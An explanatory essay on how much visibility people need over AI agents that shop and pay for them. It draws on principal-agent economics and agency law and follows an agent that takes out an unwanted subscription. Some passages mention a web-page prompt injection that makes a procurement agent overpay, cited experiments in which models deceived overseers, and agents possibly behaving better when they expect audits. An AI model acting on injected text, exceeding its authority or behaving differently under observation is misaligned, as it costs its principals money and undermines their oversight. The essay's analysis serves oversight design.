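# How much visibility principals need over AI agents that act for them

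## Principals, agents and the ways of seeing what an agent does

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for somebody, such as buying goods, sending messages or deleting files, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces answers. People and firms now give agents access to their accounts and money. They therefore face the same problem as employers and shareholders, who can't watch everything others do in their name but may have to bear the consequences. How much a person needs to see depends on what could go wrong and on whether she approves an action before or after it happens.

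A householder tells an agent to restock household goods on the first of each month, usually about $60 worth, and to pay with a card she has saved. She is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for. The *agent* is whoever or whatever acts for her, in this case software. The shop and the bank that issued the card are *third parties*, which deal with the agent but expect her to pay. In the third month, the agent finds detergent at a third off, available only to buyers who sign up for a year of deliveries, and signs her up without her knowledge. This is an *information asymmetry*, in which the agent knows or does things that the principal cannot observe. *Visibility* is the information she has, or could get by looking, about what the agent is doing and has done.

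Economists call someone an agent if their choices affect a person who relies on them. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for someone who has agreed to act for a principal, under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position towards third parties. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot itself make that agreement, owe duties or pay damages.

The householder's standing order is only slightly beyond what companies now offer. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gave reordering paper towels as a sample task for the buying agents that OpenAI and Visa announced in June 2026. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for its personal agents, which are called Dots. The service does not yet allow standing orders. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make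 purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that users will in time "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters", such as spending limits or time periods.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot would have given the householder a list of things to buy, perhaps with prices, and she would then have done the shopping herself. The agent has to work out from earlier orders what is running low, compare shops, fill a basket, pick a delivery date and pay. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, makes much the same distinction in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). Agents break a goal into subtasks, fetch live data from other services, remember past interactions and carry out actions such as payments. Today's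 chatbots mostly generate responses and leave the user to act on them.

Agents differ technically from simple applications in what developers attach to the language model. The first version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts. A simple application has a model, instructions and sometimes a memory. An agent also has planning, which lets it lay out a series of steps; tools, which let it write to a database or make a transaction; and protocols, which give it a standard way to communicate with those tools and with other agents.

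IMDA also distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of things it has permission to do, from its *autonomy*, the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to do them. People tend to conflate the two when they call an agent powerful. An agent that can order from only one shop has a small action-space even if it chooses every item. An agent that controls the householder's web browser can do whatever she could do there, including things she never thought to forbid. The subscription resulted from both properties, because the agent was able to accept a year-long contract and free to decide that this was a good idea.

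### Four instruments

The householder can oversee such an agent in four ways. They apply at different times, and some give her information while others give her control.

| Instrument | When it works | What it shows her | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Before the act | The particular purchase or plan that awaits her decision | Whatever she refuses |
| Spending limit | At the moment of payment, under a ceiling she set earlier | Nothing about purchases below the ceiling | Payments above the ceiling |
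| Live monitoring | While the agent works | Its actions as they happen, or alerts about odd ones | Later steps, if someone or some program can pause the agent in time |
| Activity log | After the act | What she told the agent, what it did and what came back | Nothing that has already happened |

An *approval step* is a point at which the agent must stop until someone agrees to a specific action or plan. IMDA describes four levels of approval. At the first, a person approves every step. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before any payment, and at the third only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. The householder wants the fourth level but would probably be wise to start at the second. The industry has started there too. Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expects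 most agent purchases at first to involve a notification asking the consumer to approve. One approval a month is no burden for the householder, but approving every order would be for a firm whose agents place thousands. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale". The *agency costs* of delegating include the attention that approvals take up and whatever the principal still loses when the agent gets things wrong.

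A *spending limit* is a ceiling, per purchase or per period, that a system outside the agent enforces. The outside enforcement matters most, because if the householder only writes "don't spend more than $80" in her instructions, she depends on the agent to understand and follow them. A payment provider that refuses any charge above $80 enforces the limit regardless of what the agent understood. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical specification for payment companies, also enforces limits outside the agent. In place of the card number, the merchant receives a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry date.

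*Live monitoring* means that a person or a program follows the agent's activity as it happens. Few householders will sit and watch an agent shop, so software does most of the monitoring. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to call a tool, and also suggests using agents to monitor other agents. The best argument for live monitoring is that some harm cannot be undone. A householder cannot take back her home address, for example, once the agent has given it to a dubious website. *AudAgent* (2025), which presents a tool that checks how agents handle personal data, argues that reading logs afterwards is insufficient because users have to spot a privacy risk in time to intervene. But monitoring prevents harm only if it comes with the power to pause the agent; otherwise the householder just learns of the harm sooner.

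An *activity log* is a stored record of the agent's instructions, actions and results. Its value depends heavily on what developers include in it. The householder would learn almost nothing from an entry reading "1 March, 09:14, order placed, success". *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats identifiers, timestamps and status codes as insufficient unless the log also holds the input and result of each operation. For the detergent order, these would include the offer the agent saw, the terms it accepted and the shop's confirmation.

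A log lets her see what the agent bought but can't block a purchase, and a spending limit blocks some purchases without showing her the ones it allows. Both can work as intended and still leave her with a contract she did not want, as with the detergent subscription. Its first delivery costs $8, too little to push the month's order over $80, so the payment goes through. The log records the purchase, including the subscription terms, but by then the shop has the order. A limit of $5 per item would have blocked the subscription, but also most of the coffee. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* likewise lists logging, rate limits and human approval as separate controls, and of the three it ties only logging to the principle of accountability.

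The instruments can still partly substitute for one another. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what their AI assistants may do, one respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so as not to have to pay attention all the time. Yet 47.7 per cent of the survey's respondents wanted more transparency about what the agent was doing, and several interviewees asked for a record they could review later. Tight limits reduce how much a principal needs to watch, but she cannot learn from the limits alone whether the agent did a good job within them.

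### Permission before and acceptance after

When the householder sets up the monthly order she *authorises in advance*: she gives permission for acts that have not happened yet. When she discovers the subscription she faces another decision. Suppose that it went beyond what she had permitted. She can object, or she can *ratify* it, which means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards so that it binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. (Whether it did go beyond her permission is a matter for the legal tests of authority, which look at what she told the agent and at what her own conduct led the shop to believe.)

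These decisions call for different information. In January the householder cannot know what detergent will cost in March or which shop will have it, and if she had to know, there might be no point in delegating the shopping. But she can know which shops the agent may use, what kinds of goods it may buy, how much it may spend, whether it may commit her beyond the current month, and what will stop it if it tries. She also needs some idea of how reliable it is. A spending limit helps because it restricts acts whose details she cannot foresee.

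Ratification concerns one act that has already taken place, so the details exist, and general confidence in the agent is no substitute for knowing them. She needs the *material facts*, which are those a principal must know about the act for ratification to bind. Here they would plausibly include the price, the seller, the twelve-month term and any charge for cancelling. A monthly summary that reads "detergent, $8, saved 33%" is accurate but omits the one thing she would object to, so she needs a detailed log to make this decision.

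An approval step is a form of advance authorisation because it comes before the act. It also resembles ratification, because the basket is already full and the terms are known, so she can decide on the sort of facts that ratification would require. That makes it the most informative kind of permission, but also the kind that demands the most attention. It works only if the screen shows her the subscription. IMDA sensibly recommends that approval requests be short and easy to digest, with no long logs or raw data, but someone then has to choose what to leave out.

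Records of one decision can inform the other. Six months of clean logs give the householder a reason to raise the limit or drop the approval step, and a clear record of what she permitted in January helps her tell in March whether there is anything to ratify. IMDA wants organisations to record such delegations for traceability, and adds that users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. The CMA discusses a similar case, an agent that manages a consumer's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. It suggests mandatory confirmation before high-risk actions, strong audit logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions.

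### Visibility as Chan and colleagues defined it

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) introduced the term visibility to this field in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They define it as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use AI agents. They chose the word over "transparency" because they thought it somewhat more common among regulators, and they distinguish both from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. Their definition is broader than the householder's problem because they want to inform regulators, researchers and the public as well as users. They expect most of the information to come from the *deployer*, the company that runs the agent and can therefore already see its inputs and outputs. But they also compare their measures to ordinary delegation, in which employers supervise staff and shareholders audit managers.

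"Visibility into AI Agents" assesses three measures. The first, *agent identifiers*, shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. A deployer could attach an "agent card" to the identifier, listing details such as the agent's permissions and its user's name. This mainly helps third parties. For example, a shop that could read what permissions the householder had given the agent might have refused the subscription.

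The second is real-time monitoring. Chan and colleagues stress that it doesn't require storing data, and compare it to a messaging filter that deletes a harmful message without keeping the chat. If the monitor flags a large transaction, the deployer could pause the transaction until it has verified that the user explicitly approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. The user would then need to approve only flagged actions. But because a monitor has to decide at once, it is best suited to catching breaches of clear rules, and may miss a discount with a subscription attached, which breaks no obvious rule.

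Activity logs, the third measure, are meant to catch what monitoring misses. Chan, in a summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, notes that a user or deployer who reads the logs may find that the agent took a consequential action without approval. The three measures reasonably exclude spending limits, which produce no information.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues presented these as options for further study and expressly did not call for immediate adoption. In 2026 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* listed persistent agent IDs and logs of the full chain of execution as "foundational" controls for organisations whose agents work together.

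Chan and colleagues gave two reasons for caution. The first is privacy. If agents do much of what people used to do themselves, information about the agents is close to being information about their users, and it may be easier to collect than information about people was because it passes through a few deployers. Even a log of household shopping can reveal an illness, a new baby or an empty house. The second is power. If banks and shops serve only agents from approved deployers, users will feel pressure to choose those deployers, even if the companies log a lot and their agents fit the users' needs badly. Companies have already moved to control agents' access. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Meta's shopping agent from its site almost immediately, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November 2026, although neither case, as she describes them, depended on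 identifiers.

They propose matching data collection to the risk of the activity and giving each party only the detail it needs for a legitimate purpose. An agent that trades securities might then face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader does. An agent that buys detergent would justify much less, and the fullest record of what it did could stay with the householder. But they warn that visibility is not enough by itself, because the people an agent harms may know exactly what it did and have no power to intervene.

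## Economic theory: when checking an agent is worth its cost

The householder could approve every item in the basket, compare the prices herself and read the whole log each month. She would catch most of the agent's mistakes, but the checking would be about as much work as doing the shopping herself. The standard economic account of this trade-off is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which studied managers who run companies with shareholders' money. It defines agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on *bonding* (guarantees that it will not do certain harmful things, or will pay if it does) and the *residual loss*, which is what the principal still loses when the agent's decisions are not the best ones for her. Monitoring here includes budget restrictions and operating rules, so spending limits count as monitoring too.

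Since agency costs are a sum, spending more on one part makes sense only if it saves more on another. Suppose a firm's agents make 1,000 purchases a month at $60 each, 1 per cent are wrong, and a wrong purchase wastes the full price. With no checks, the firm loses $600 a month. It then pays an employee to review every purchase, at 50 cents each (about a minute's work at $30 an hour), and she stops 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The firm now spends $500 on reviews and still loses $240 to wrong purchases, so it is $140 worse off than with no checks. If the purchases cost $100 each, the same reviews would leave it $100 better off.

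Approval steps are much older than software. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all control agency problems by separating the ratification and monitoring of decisions from their initiation and implementation. An agent that fills a basket and waits for the householder follows the same pattern. (By "ratification" they mean approving a proposal before anyone carries it out, unlike lawyers.)

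### Which information is worth having

Economists distinguish hidden information from hidden action. *Hidden information* is what the principal doesn't know about the agent before she delegates to it, such as how often it misreads subscription terms. *Hidden action* is what the agent then does out of her sight, such as which offers it passes over. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists another problem from the same literature, non-verifiability, which means that the principal can know what happened and still be unable to prove it to a court.

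More data does not necessarily help the principal. In the model in Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the agent chooses how hard to work, effort and luck together produce a result, and the principal sees only the result. She can tie the agent's pay to it, but the agent then loses pay for bad luck as well as for laziness. Holmstrom proved that an extra signal allows a contract that is better for both of them if, and only if, it carries information about the agent's action that the result does not. Let a be the action, x the result and y the signal. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into g(x, y) × h(x, a), because anyone who knows x then learns nothing more about a from y.

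His example is a repairman who maintains some parts of a machine. The machine may break down because of one of those parts or because of a part he has no control over, and the owner can't tell which from the date of the breakdown. If she can find out which part failed, she can pay him more when it was not one of his, and it costs her less to get the same effort from him.

The same test applies to the householder, even though she does not pay her agent by results. A log entry that reads "order placed, success" is of little use to her because it would appear after a bad order as well as a good one. To be useful, a signal must also be able to change what she does next. She has no wage to adjust, but she can narrow the agent's permissions or replace it, for example.

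Holmstrom's result concerns signals that cost nothing, and he points out that it doesn't establish how much they are worth, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding how much to check. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) likewise notes that although the theory shows more precise signals help, the benefit is hard to quantify and compare with the cost. Holmstrom does mention that a principal can economise by investigating only after a sufficiently bad result or by investigating at random.

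*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a situation in which only the owner of an income knows its size, unless someone pays to verify it. The contract Townsend derived resembles ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the borrower's finances only when he says he cannot pay it. A borrower who pays in full gains nothing by lying, so the lender has no reason to inspect him.

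The householder could likewise ignore orders of about $60 from her usual shops and check only those that the agent reports as unusual. But Townsend's borrower knows his own income, while the agent can be wrong about what it has ordered. If it has misread the subscription terms, it will report a normal order, and she will not check it. She should therefore decide what to check using records that the agent does not write, such as the shop's confirmation or the payment provider's record of a recurring charge.

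### The review threshold

The arithmetic behind the firm's reviews gives a general rule for approval steps. A review costs c. The act is wrong with probability p, the reviewer stops a wrong act with probability d (the *catch rate*), and a wrong act that goes through costs L. Without a review, the principal expects to lose p × L. With one, she pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L from the wrong acts that the reviewer misses. The review pays when

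p × d × L > c, or in other words L > c / (p × d).

With a 50-cent review and one wrong act in a hundred, the threshold depends heavily on how good the reviewer is.

| Catch rate | Smallest loss that justifies a review |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50 |
| 60% | $83 |
| 15% | $333 |

A $200 purchase is worth showing to the reviewer who catches 60 per cent of mistakes and not to the one who catches 15 per cent. A firm that responds to poor reviewing by demanding more reviews is therefore wasting its money, at least on the smaller purchases. (Both rates are illustrations; real ones come from controlled experiments.)

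Researchers working on quite different problems use the same rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which concerns ways of combining probability estimates, gives the standard version, in which a reviewer misses nothing and an answer should be reviewed when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review, and its condition becomes the one above if the probability of such an error is p × (1 − d). It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document, because the consequences of an error differ. For the same reason, no single threshold suits every purchase.

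L is the whole loss, which may be much larger than the displayed price. The detergent costs $8 today, but twelve monthly deliveries cost $96, above the $83 threshold. An approval rule based only on today's charge would allow the subscription without a check.

Reviewing an agent's work also delays other tasks. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models an office where people check AI drafts, adds the cost of that delay to the price of the reviewer's time. If the delay costs another 50 cents, the $83 threshold doubles to $167. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) covers the related case of an agent that lacks a fact, such as which brand the householder prefers, and can either search for it or ask her. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the cost of asking (her attention and the wait), exceeds the cost of the search. After a certain number of failed searches, the agent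 should ask. If asking costs little, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

Reviewers also catch a smaller share of mistakes when they have too much to review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex. It recommends automatically blocking dangerous actions and allowing low-risk ones, so that a person reviews only the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Needlessly reviewing a $10 purchase can therefore cost more than the 50 cents for the review itself, because it makes the reviewer less likely to catch a mistake in a $500 purchase.

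Reviewers sometimes block correct acts. If a reviewer blocks each correct act with probability f, at a cost of B, the review pays only when p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B. If she blocks one correct order in fifty, and each blocked order costs $5 in delay and lost discounts, the threshold rises from $83 to about $100. If she blocks one in ten, it rises to $166. Even a low rate of false alarms matters here, because correct orders outnumber wrong ones by ninety-nine to one.

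A principal loses less from a mistake if she notices it in time to undo it. Suppose an agent buys a $200 software licence that she can cancel within a month for a $10 fee. If she would notice a mistaken purchase in time nine times in ten, the mistake costs her 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $200 = $29 on average. That is below $83, so an approval step isn't worth it. If she rarely reads her log and would notice only four times in ten, the average cost is $124 and the approval step is worth it. A log that she reads can therefore replace approval, but only for acts she can reverse.

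Developers often use a simpler rule. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent turns to a human if it estimates that its chance of success is too low, if the act is irreversible, or if the act costs more than the agent may spend on its own. This rule is easy to program because it needs no estimate of the catch rate, but it ignores whether the human is likely to notice a problem. Any one of these conditions is enough, so even trivial irreversible acts need approval. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so the householder would have to approve every order, whatever the spending limit.

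### Mistakes that repeat

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, but the threshold treats each act as a separate risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Text on a vendor's web page tells any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, but together they could total 2 million rupees.

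A smaller example shows how checks and limits contain such a loss. A faulty agent makes ten wrong purchases a day at $40 each.

| Control | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| $50 limit per purchase, no checks | $400 a day, without end |
| Weekly check | $2,800 |
| Daily check | $400 |
| $300 limit per week | $300 in any week |

The per-purchase limit does nothing, because no purchase exceeds it. The weekly limit allows seven purchases, for $280, and blocks the eighth. It is the tightest of these controls and works even if nobody is looking. But it resets each week, so if nobody ever looks, the agent wastes another $280 the next week. It also applies to good and bad purchases alike, so the bad ones may use up the money for everything else. The householder still needs a per-purchase limit, because otherwise one $300 mistake could take the whole week's budget.

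The figures for daily and weekly checks assume that the checker will find the fault. If she has a 60 per cent chance of finding it each day, the expected loss under daily checks is $667, and more if she misses it on Tuesday for the same reason she missed it on Monday. She must also be able to stop the agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that a vendor may operate an agent whose authority comes from a customer, in which case the customer can end its authority and the vendor can shut it down.

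Daily checks are cheap compared with such losses. If the fault is equally likely to start on any day, it runs for an average of four days under weekly checks and costs $1,600, while daily checks limit the cost to $400. The six extra checks cost $3 a week, so they are worth it if a fault like this starts more than about once in 400 weeks.

Repetition also makes early reviews more valuable than the threshold suggests, because a reviewer who catches the first wrong purchase may prevent all the later ones. If L covers only a single $40 purchase, the threshold never justifies a 50-cent review, so L should also include the later losses that the review may prevent. It makes sense to closely review a new agent's first purchases, and its first purchases after an update.

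Darapaneni and colleagues have a formula for mistakes that spread. Let a be the share of acts that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from an unreviewed act. The cost per act is then

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa),

where β measures how far mistakes spread through other unreviewed acts. If they do not spread at all, the best policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, a mixture can be best. With β at 1.5 and the harm about a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves 78 per cent of acts unreviewed. When the harm is 80 per cent of the cost of a review, it leaves only 8 per cent. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that nobody has estimated these quantities. Their formula also assumes that reviewers miss nothing, so it recommends too much reviewing where catch rates are low.

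They borrow a limit on total spending from the economics of cybersecurity, where, under broad assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. This limit depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the last, which may not be true of approval steps. For the firm with $100 purchases, reviews cost half of the expected loss and still paid for themselves.

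### When seeing more makes an agent worse

Economists have also found cases in which more information makes a principal worse off, even when the information is free.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, considered a principal who cannot commit in advance to dismissing an agent for poor results. If she doesn't know why the results were poor, she will probably dismiss him, and fear of dismissal makes him work. If she can easily find out that he is able and was merely unlucky, she will keep him, and because he knows this, he works less hard. The argument does not carry over to an AI agent that is indifferent to being replaced, but it may apply to the company that sells it. A customer who studies the log and decides that a confusing shop page caused the mistake will probably forgive the company. A customer who judges only by results may switch to a competitor, which gives the company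 a reason to make its agent better at reading confusing pages.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) argues that it matters whether the principal sees the agent's actions or their consequences. An agent who wants to look competent, and knows that the principal is watching his actions, does what people expect of a competent agent even when his own information points the other way. Watching the consequences does not cause this problem. The argument does not apply to ordinary monitoring by users, because an AI shopping agent has no career to protect and will not act more conventionally because a user reads its log. It does apply, by analogy, to how developers train agents. If they reward an agent for steps that look sensible to human raters, it may learn to prefer those steps to ones that work.

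Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Whoever has the information tends to have real authority. A principal who knows nothing about the options will usually accept the agent's proposal if their interests are reasonably close, because she has no better option. This applies to software almost unchanged, since it depends on what the principal knows, not on what the agent wants. If the approval screen reads "detergent, $8, saved 33%", the householder has formal authority over the subscription, but the agent or whoever designed the screen has real authority. Her catch rate for this mistake is zero, so the approval step isn't worthwhile however large the loss.

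Aghion and Tirole also argued that an agent puts more effort into finding good options when the principal is unlikely to overrule him. This argument depends on motivation, so it is not a reason to leave software unsupervised.

### Whether the theory fits software

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, thinks principal-agent theory describes the problems of AI agents well but doubts its usual remedies will work. Employers can offer bonuses and threaten dismissal because people care about money and reputation, but software does not necessarily care about either. Developers could perhaps program an agent to value its own resources so that fines would affect it, but this would create the conflict of interest that the fines were meant to control.

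Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who puts his own interests ahead of the shareholders' lacks loyalty, but a customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which a penalty would not supply. The detergent subscription also looks like a failure of competence, because the agent was trying to save the householder money and did not understand what she would object to.

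His objections to monitoring are practical. AI agents may work at superhuman speed and scale, act in ways people find hard to predict, and do work whose quality is hard to judge even afterwards. Relying heavily on human overseers also defeats the purpose of having an agent. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways, and people may trust this arrangement too much. Monitoring also "identifies problems" without penalising or preventing them.

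This argument is persuasive about people who review individual acts, but less so about monitoring in Jensen and Meckling's wider sense. For example, a $300 weekly limit prevents larger losses however fast the agent works. Penalties may also be useful if they fall on companies. Kolt cites the argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage, and he makes liability one of his three principles for governing agents.

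Darapaneni and colleagues (2026) keep the framework but explain differently why agents go wrong. They argue that an AI agent has no interests of its own, but its decisions still differ from the principal's because she cannot write down everything she wants, because the agent uses information she never sees, and because she sees its results but not how it reached them. For example, an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Since incentive pay is useless on an agent without interests, they conclude that the remaining options are monitoring and a form of bonding in which developers build constraints into the agent.

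LaCroix reaches a similar position. Human principals and agents bring their own values to the relationship, whereas an AI agent's objectives come from its programmers, and nobody can specify those objectives completely. Even a perfect objective would not be enough if the principal could not check the agent's output. LaCroix also asks who the principals are, since developers, users and other people affected by a system may want different things, and an agent can serve one at another's expense.

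Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the theory to teams in which a supervising agent gives tasks to other agents and combines their answers. The supervisor does not see everything the others have read, and usually gets an explanation written afterwards instead of the reasoning itself. Rauba and colleagues reject the assumption that the supervisor can verify the other agents' work with little effort. They also cite experiments in which language models pursued their own goals and deceived their overseers, and infer that economists' methods for changing incentives could be useful after all.

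The disagreement with Kolt is about whether an agent's behaviour depends on what it expects to happen to it. The theory of information applies either way, but the theory of incentives mostly fails if behaviour doesn't depend on this. Kolt acknowledges limited but growing evidence of self-interest in AI agents. Some of the evidence that Rauba and colleagues cite comes from simulations in which a model faced replacement, a situation very different from an everyday purchase such as ordering detergent. For such purchases, it seems safer to assume that an agent's mistakes come from incompetence rather than self-interest.

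Teams of agents lose information even if every member is honest. Darapaneni and colleagues suppose that each agent in a chain loses 3 per cent of what the principal intended. If no agent corrects another's misunderstanding, the loss is 14.1 per cent after five agents and 26.3 per cent after ten. They recommend that each agent pass on no more authority than it received, and that at least one agent in the chain check its work against an independent source.

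Random audits may not deter software as they deter people. Holmstrom observed that if a check reveals exactly what an agent did, and penalties can be high enough, even a tiny chance of a check will make the agent behave. This deterrent has limits even with people. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, showed that a signal about effort may be worthless for a contract when the agent's liability is limited, because there may be no pay left to take away. The problem is most extreme for software that has no money of its own.

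Suppose a firm audits 500 of its AI agents' 10,000 monthly purchases at random. If 1 per cent of all purchases are wrong and the auditor catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones she checks, she will find about three of the 100 wrong purchases. Fear of an audit might have kept employees from making many of the other 97, but it does not deter software that does not respond to penalties.

The three findings are still useful for diagnosis because they let the firm estimate p, which it needs to set the review threshold. Small samples are not much help, since an audit of 100 purchases would find no mistakes 55 per cent of the time. An audit needs to cover about 500 purchases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. A householder who places one order a month will never make enough purchases to estimate p herself, so she has to rely on test results or other customers' experience.

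The firm can measure the catch rate too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known mistakes into the approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. But the experiments on deception suggest that agents might behave better when they expect a check. If they do, the firm will underestimate p when it announces an audit in advance, so it should choose which purchases to audit only after the agents have made them.

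## Legal doctrine: what an agent may do on authority given in advance

A firm that audits 500 of its agents' 10,000 monthly purchases usually has to pay for the other 9,500 too. If the agents were employees, the reason would be the law of agency. A principal can authorise a whole class of acts in advance, and those acts bind her whether or not she hears of them.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard statement of this law in the United States. It summarises rules that judges have developed, and courts widely follow it although it is not a statute. The rules concern people and organisations, so we will assume for now that the householder's shopping agent is a human assistant.

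### Actual and apparent authority

Under § 2.01, the assistant has *actual authority* for an act if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the householder wants him to do it. His belief must rest on something she has said or done towards him. In January she told him to restock the household goods every month for about $60. That instruction lets him buy detergent in March without asking her first, even though neither of them knew the price in January.

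No instruction covers everything, so an agent's actual authority includes acts that the instruction only implies. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority, because the employer stressed the urgency and set no price. In an earlier version of the example, in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the employer sets a limit of $100. The assistant may then choose a $95 service over a $75 one if he has a good reason, but if he spends $150 he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

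The detergent subscription is a harder case, but the assistant probably lacked actual authority to take it out. The householder had asked for monthly shopping, and nothing she said suggested that he could commit her for a year. A careful assistant would have checked with her, and Kolt notes that agents sometimes have a legal obligation to seek clarification. A court could disagree, since she uses detergent all year, the offer saved her a third, and the month's order stayed within the usual range.

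She may still have to pay. Under §§ 2.03 and 3.03, the assistant has *apparent authority* if the shop reasonably believes that he may act for her and her own conduct led to that belief. His assurances alone are not enough, but she opened the account, saved her card on it and paid for two months of orders that he placed. A shop that sells $8 subscriptions to thousands of households would have little reason to doubt that this one was authorized.

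A private spending limit may not protect her either. Suppose she has told the assistant never to spend more than $80, and he misreads a pack size and orders goods for $140. He had no actual authority to do so. But the shop doesn't know about the limit, and $140 is not an unusual amount for a household to spend, so she probably owes the money. If he had ordered $14,000 worth of detergent, the shop should have questioned his authority. Her position is no better if the shop thinks the assistant is buying for himself, because under § 2.06 a hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give an agent less authority than a third party would have expected him to have.

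A limit therefore protects her only if it blocks the payment or the shop can see it. A payment token with a maximum amount can do both. A shop that holds a token capped at $80 would find it hard to claim it believed the agent was authorized to spend $140.

Withdrawing authority raises the same problem. If she dismisses the assistant, his actual authority ends once he has notice of the dismissal. His apparent authority lasts as long as the shop can reasonably believe he still acts for her, so she should tell the shop or cut off his access to the account.

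These rules favour the shop because, as Desai and Riedl point out, principals who could disown bad deals would keep only the good ones, and third parties could never rely on an agent. *A Theory of Agency Law* (Dalley, 2011) similarly bases the whole subject on the idea that those who choose to use agents should bear the costs as well as enjoy the benefits.

### What silence permits

A principal can also widen an agent's authority by not objecting to what the agent does. The American Law Institute's previous Restatement, from 1958, included a rule that a principal who acquiesces in a series of acts indicates that the agent may do similar things in future. The current definition of actual authority leads to the same result, because authority depends on what the agent can reasonably infer from the principal's conduct, including her silence about things she knows.

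Suppose the householder notices the detergent subscription in March and says nothing. The assistant takes out another for coffee in April and one for toothpaste in May, and she sees both and doesn't object. By June he could reasonably think that she doesn't mind small subscriptions for things she regularly buys, but not that she wants a two-year phone contract.

Her silence can also make her liable to the shop. Under §§ 2.05 and 2.06, someone who has notice that a third party may be relying on a mistaken belief about an agent must take reasonable steps to correct it, or she may be liable for the third party's losses.

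A user who reads her agent's activity logs and never objects is in much the same position as the householder who watched the subscriptions accumulate. If she doesn't read them, she can argue that she never knew, and acquiescence ordinarily requires knowledge. But the rules on a third party's reliance require only *notice*, which includes facts that a person has reason to know. A log in her inbox that lists "detergent, 12-month subscription, $8 a month" might well give her notice even if she never opens it, but an entry that reads "order placed, success" would not.

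A good log therefore makes it harder for the principal to plead ignorance. That legal disadvantage seems worth accepting, since the log also lets her object before a pattern forms. She should object to the first unwanted subscription, even if it is too small to be worth cancelling, and she should tell the shop as well as the agent. A firm could also state in its instructions that silence about a log entry is never permission. An employee could then hardly claim to have believed otherwise, but the statement would not affect a shop that had not seen it.

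### What a human agent owes the principal

The law makes a human agent partly responsible for keeping the principal informed. Under § 8.09, he must stay within his actual authority and follow lawful instructions. Under § 8.12, he must keep accounts of the money he handles for the principal and show them to her. Under § 8.11, he must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows, or should know, she would want. The assistant would therefore have had to mention the twelve-month term even if she did not ask. Kolt notes that if they later argued about whether he had told her enough, the burden of proof would be on him.

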